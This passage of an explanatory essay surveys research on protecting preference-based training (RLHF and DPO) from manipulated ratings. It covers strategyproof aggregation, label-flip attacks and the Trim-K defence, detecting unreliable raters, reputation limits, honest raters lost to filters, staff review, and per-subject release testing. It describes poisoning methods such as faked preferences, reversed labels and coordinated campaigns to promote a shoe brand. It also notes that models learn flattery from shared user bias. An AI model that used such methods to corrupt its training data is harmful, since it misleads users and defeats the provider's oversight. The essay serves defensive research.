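One of their examples has two raters and two possible answers. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. If both raters are truthful, A is worth 1 point to them in total and B is worth 0.75, so the provider trains the model towards A. But the first rater can pretend to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail. This lowers her reported value for A to 0 and A's total to 0.5, so the provider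 chooses B, which she actually prefers.

With more raters, a single strategic rater can make an existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, produce an almost worthless model. The rater pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and the method selects an answer with a lot of that feature. In the paper's example, however, each of the other raters has only a weak preference, and the false preference is about as strong as all of theirs combined. A chatbot user could not easily do this, because one click is no stronger than another. The danger arises if a provider estimates each user's preferences separately and gives strong ones more weight.

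Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any method that completely removes the incentive to lie (a strategyproof method) can do k times worse than the best possible model. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. According to this theorem, when an election can have at least three outcomes, the only voting rule that never rewards a lie is one that always follows the same voter.

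Suppose a provider always followed one of its 100 raters. Nobody would have a reason to lie, since the chosen rater would get their preferred answer by being honest and the other 99 would have no influence. But if the chosen rater slightly preferred an answer that was worthless to the others over one that everyone loved, the model would deliver about a hundredth of the satisfaction it could have.

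That is the worst case, and a proposed compromise removes most of the incentive to manipulate feedback. It uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much that person values each feature, with a margin of error. It then takes the median across raters for each feature and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

Suppose five raters value a cheerful tone at −2, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Both the mean and the median are 1. If the first rater claims −20 instead, the mean falls to −2.6 but the median is still 1. This protection depends on whether the provider can adjust each feature independently, for example by adding detail without losing warmth.

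Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour, the guarantee has two parts:

most a rater can gain by lying: √(d/n)

most the model can fall short of the best one: √(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each rater. The gain from lying shrinks only when each rater supplies more comparisons, so adding raters does not reduce it. Adding raters reduces the first term of the shortfall but increases the second. With 10,000 comparisons per rater, and omitting the common factor √d, the two terms are 0.32 and 0.10 for 10 raters, and 0.10 and 1.00 for 100 raters. To bring the second term back to 0.10, each of the 100 raters would need to supply a million comparisons.

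These are upper limits, and the method may do better in practice, but the paper contains no experiments. The guarantee is better suited to a small panel of annotators who each make thousands of comparisons than to millions of users who each click a few times. It covers individuals who misreport, but not coordinated groups or people with many accounts, so it only partly answers the objection about targeted campaigns. It does not address shared bias, because if people share a taste for flattery, their truthful feedback will still favor it.

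### Tuning that withstands reversed labels

Another approach assumes that some comparisons are false and limits the damage they can do. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai proposed a defence for DPO against the label-reversing attacks they had designed earlier.

They again use a simple model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. In this model, reversing a comparison changes its influence on training by a fixed amount, which is larger when the two answers' features differ more. The provider can therefore calculate before training how much damage each comparison would do if someone had reversed it, without knowing whether anyone did.

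The defence, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons that could do the most damage. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. The provider needs no trusted data, but the guarantee holds only if K is at least as large as the true number of reversals. Setting K too high discards honest ratings unnecessarily.

Let N be the number of comparisons, T the total possible damage from the K that the provider removes, and s the largest possible damage from any one that it keeps. At every training step, the pull differs from what clean data would have produced by at most

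(K × s + T)/N + K × s/(N − K)

The first part of the formula allows for honest information lost in the trimming, and the second for reversed labels that remain. The same reasoning limits the error of ordinary DPO to T/N, which is smaller, so the formula doesn't show that trimming is an improvement. Trimming helps only if the removed comparisons, if correctly labelled, would have taught the model much the same as the others. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not rank the methods.

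Their main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset and reversed 30% of them. They measured how far each trained model diverged from one trained on clean data, where 0 means no difference. When the attacker reversed the comparisons that could do the most damage, ordinary DPO diverged by 0.155, the softer version by 0.064 and Trim-K by 0.018. This attack favours Trim-K, which removes the comparisons that the attacker targets.

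Trim-K helped much less against an attack designed to steer the model towards a chosen target. DPO with an added penalty for moving far from the starting model diverged by 0.1296 without Trim-K and by 0.1176 with it. In tests with fewer reversals, discarding honest data could do more harm than the attack.

The researchers call 30% a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They also trained a simple scoring model on numerical summaries of text instead of a full language model, and ran only preliminary tests on small, more complex models. A campaign to promote a shoe brand might pass through the filter, because two answers that differ only in the brand they recommend have similar features and therefore a low damage score. The method partly addresses hostile ratings in bulk, but it doesn't address a shared bias, because in that case nobody has reversed the labels.

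### Finding unreliable raters

A provider can try to identify the people who give suspicious ratings, instead of limiting the effect of every such rating. In an early study from Meta, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used labels from simulated users to train a small model to recognise abusive messages. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled correctly, and the rest were trolls, who in the standard case gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

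The filters compared each label with the prediction of a model trained on other parts of the data. One filter removed individual labels that disagreed with the prediction, another removed all the labels of users who disagreed too often, and a third did both. The table gives the final model's error rate:

| Filter | Helpers only | Standard trolls | Trolls who mark subtle abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
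| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped against standard trolls, because they misbehaved repeatedly. But all three filters made matters worse when trolls submitted only subtle abuse and labelled it safe. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of that kind. The same problem arises when a campaign targets a subject that no one else has rated, because the filter has no honest ratings to compare with the campaign's.

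The experiment was small, with 200 training messages and about ten per user, and half the users were hostile. Another test used 527 real messages to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Bad messages were again easier to spot when the person's other messages were considered, but this test covered what people wrote to the chatbot, not how they rated it.

Later methods estimate reliability while they train the model. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater a trust value α and add it to the Bradley–Terry formula:

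P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α × (r(A) − r(B)))

If A's score is 2 points higher than B's, a rater with a trust value of 1 prefers A about 88% of the time. A rater with a trust value of −1 prefers A only 12% of the time, and ratings from someone with a value of 0 carry no information. Training adjusts the scores and trust values together, so the method can reverse the ratings of people who always rate the wrong way and learn from them.

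This can go badly wrong, because reversing every score and every trust value fits the ratings equally well. The method therefore assumes that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. In synthetic tests, it found the right direction in about 99% of cases that met this condition. It also trained simulated robots better than the other methods tested when some raters were adversarial. If most raters on a subject are hostile, however, it could treat the attackers as reliable and reverse the honest ratings. Ratings on other subjects might show which raters are reliable, but an attacker could rate recipes honestly before promoting the shoe.

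*RE-PO* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be correct, then reverses the effect of labels that are probably wrong. These estimates depend partly on the model being trained, so the method may fail if that model is already badly misaligned. *SAFER* (2025) looks inside the reward model for features connected with problematic labels, regardless of who the rater is.

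Methods that rely on agreement fail when most users share a bias. If most users reward flattery, their ratings agree with one another and with a model trained on them. The few users who mark flattery down then look unreliable, and a method that reverses suspicious ratings could count their low ratings as high ones.

### Influence that raters must earn

A cap, like those in the federated learning simulations, limits every account equally, but a reputation system gives more weight to accounts that have been right before. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes such a system for websites that recommend books or films. After the person receiving a recommendation rates the item, the system, called the Influence Limiter, checks whether each earlier rater made the prediction more or less accurate.

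Raters gain influence when they improve predictions. The harm that a rater can do on the next item is limited to

total past improvement + c/n

Here n is the largest number of fake accounts the system must withstand, and c is the maximum total damage allowed from them. A new account has no record, so its damage is limited to c/n. If c is 1 and n is 1,000, a new account can do at most 0.001 units of damage. To do more, an attacker must first improve the recommendations by at least the extra amount.

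Honest newcomers start with the same tiny influence, so the system discards much of what they know. A well-informed newcomer looks much like a lucky guesser until they have rated many items. Resnick and Sami prove that any system with this level of protection must, in the worst case, discard information from each honest rater roughly in proportion to log(n/c). If c stayed at 1, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand would double the loss per honest rater. No useful system of this kind can withstand unlimited fake accounts, because it would have to discard everything that honest raters know.

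The loss would be especially severe for chatbots. Cider Chat's users gave an average of fewer than one rating each in nine weeks, so most would never earn any influence. The guarantee also adds up harm and help across items, so an account could improve answers about recipes for a year and then use its influence to promote false advice about medicine doses. A provider could prevent this by keeping a separate reputation for each subject, but users would then take even longer to earn one.

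Giving more influence to raters whose past ratings matched later verdicts makes a targeted campaign slower and more expensive. Whether it also reduces a bias that many raters share depends on who gives those verdicts. If other users do, raters who reward flattery will appear to predict quality well. If experts check a sample of answers instead, raters who consistently favour flattery over accuracy will lose influence.

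### Honest people whose ratings look unusual

Filters also exclude honest accounts, and when attackers are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can exclude more honest accounts than hostile ones. Suppose a million accounts rate answers and 1,000 of them are hostile. A filter that catches 90% of the hostile accounts and wrongly excludes 1% of the honest ones would remove 900 hostile accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so about 92% of the accounts it removed would be honest.

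Losing 1% of honest raters would hardly matter if the mistakes were spread evenly across users, but a filter based on disagreement will mostly exclude people with unusual needs or opinions. If all 9,990 wrongly excluded raters belonged to a community of 20,000, that community would lose about half its ratings. The filter would also remove the people best able to oppose a campaign on subjects the community knows well, as happened with the rare photographs in Wang and colleagues' tests.

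Even a filter that ignores people's opinions can change the overall verdict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied 100 annotators who rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Annotators who rated similar prompts more consistently gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent ones. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

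The annotators' demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a provider could not have screened for it in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues do not settle whether such filtering would produce a better reward model, but they show that a filter can shift a model's standards even if it removes no attackers.

A consistency filter may also help a campaign, because hostile raters are often more consistent than honest ones. In another dataset, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Someone paid to promote a shoe would give it full marks every time. If 1% of raters are hostile and the filter removes 30% of the honest raters but none of the hostile ones, the hostile share rises to 1.4%.

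Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, criticises reputation systems that depend on secret algorithms or on outside information about who is malicious. The paper's protocol limits the damage from each malicious user and protects every group of honest users at once, even groups with incompatible tastes. But it is designed for people deciding whether to interact with one another, where each group can make its own choices. A provider could do something similar by personalising answers, but then a small hostile group could train the model to mislead people who resemble its members.

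### Using ratings to find problems

A provider can avoid much of this difficulty by not using ratings as a reward. Software companies already use complaints to find faults. *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?* (2019) mentions a study of negative reviews on Google's app store, in which Hassan and colleagues found that updates that removed features or caused interface problems increased complaints the most. According to *On the Automated Processing of User Feedback* (2024), support teams at companies such as Spotify ask users to clarify their feedback, and a bot could sort the feedback and collect missing details.

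For a chatbot, software could group rated conversations by subject and send some to trained staff. The staff would check the answers against reliable sources and write better ones where needed, and the model would learn only from their work. If attackers submitted a thousand thumbs-up ratings for answers recommending a shoe, the ratings would lead staff to read the answers about it but would not train the model to recommend it.

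Attackers could still waste the staff's time or distract them with complaints about a competitor's product. A larger problem is the number of staff needed. If one person can examine 100 conversations a day, checking the lower estimate of 2.5 million daily ratings for ChatGPT would take 25,000 people, while checking ten conversations on each of 1,000 subjects would take only 100 people. Choosing conversations by subject also ensures that staff check some on rare subjects, whereas a simple random sample would mostly contain popular ones.

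This approach protects well against targeted campaigns as long as the staff are harder to manipulate than the ratings. It addresses users' shared biases only if the staff also examine answers that users liked, because people who enjoy flattery seldom complain about it. The provider also loses information that ratings convey well, such as whether users find answers too long, and the staff may have biases of their own.

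### Training signals that do not come from users

Providers that keep using ratings as a reward can combine them with signals that have different weaknesses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people tend to prefer long answers and can be fooled by fluent, confident mistakes. It recommends controlling for length in evaluations and using fact-checking, expert labels and answers based on retrieved documents to counter confident mistakes.

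Suppose a campaign raises the predicted approval of a false claim about a shoe from 0.60 to 0.93. If the provider adds a fact-checker's score of 1 for true answers and 0 for false ones, the false claim gets 0.93 in total, while an honest answer with a predicted approval of 0.60 gets 1.60. But if the campaign promotes one good shoe over another, both answers are true and get the same score from the fact-checker, so the campaign's ratings still determine which one scores higher.

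Independent signals are therefore the most direct way to counter a shared bias on questions that someone can check, and they also stop campaigns that depend on false claims. They are less useful for recommendations, tone and contested opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues say human preferences may come to matter less as developers rely more on rewards that software can verify, but that they remain central to safety training and personalisation.

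The signals also need to be independent. An AI judge trained on the same users' ratings would probably repeat their bias, and in Williams and colleagues' experiments, models used as filters let borderline conversations through. Expert labels avoid users' preference for answers that match their own opinions, but experts are expensive and may share other biases.

### Testing individual subjects before release

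A provider can also look for the effects of manipulation in the finished model. To find narrow changes, such as a new preference for a particular shoe, the provider could ask the old and new versions the same questions on many subjects and compare the answers within each subject. A test for one known fault, such as the sycophancy test OpenAI has promised, would not reveal such a preference.

Suppose the old version recommends a certain brand in 20% of answers and the new one in 50%. With 100 answers from each version, a test with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would detect this change almost nine times in ten. If the provider measured one behaviour on each of 2,000 subjects, it would need 200,000 answers from each version and could expect about two false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it could expect about a hundred.

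These tests answer the objection about targeted campaigns if they cover the right subjects and measure the right behaviour. The provider could start with subjects where a few accounts supplied most of the ratings or where approval rose suddenly, then add subjects such as medicine, where even a small change could be dangerous. An attacker who knew the list could target a subject that isn't on it, so part of the list should be secret and change with each release.

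Comparing two versions of a model can reveal that a shared bias has grown, but not that the older version already had it. If advice to run on sore knees is equally common in both versions' answers, the comparison shows no difference. To detect the existing bias, the provider needs correct answers from a source other than the old model or its users, such as advice written by doctors.
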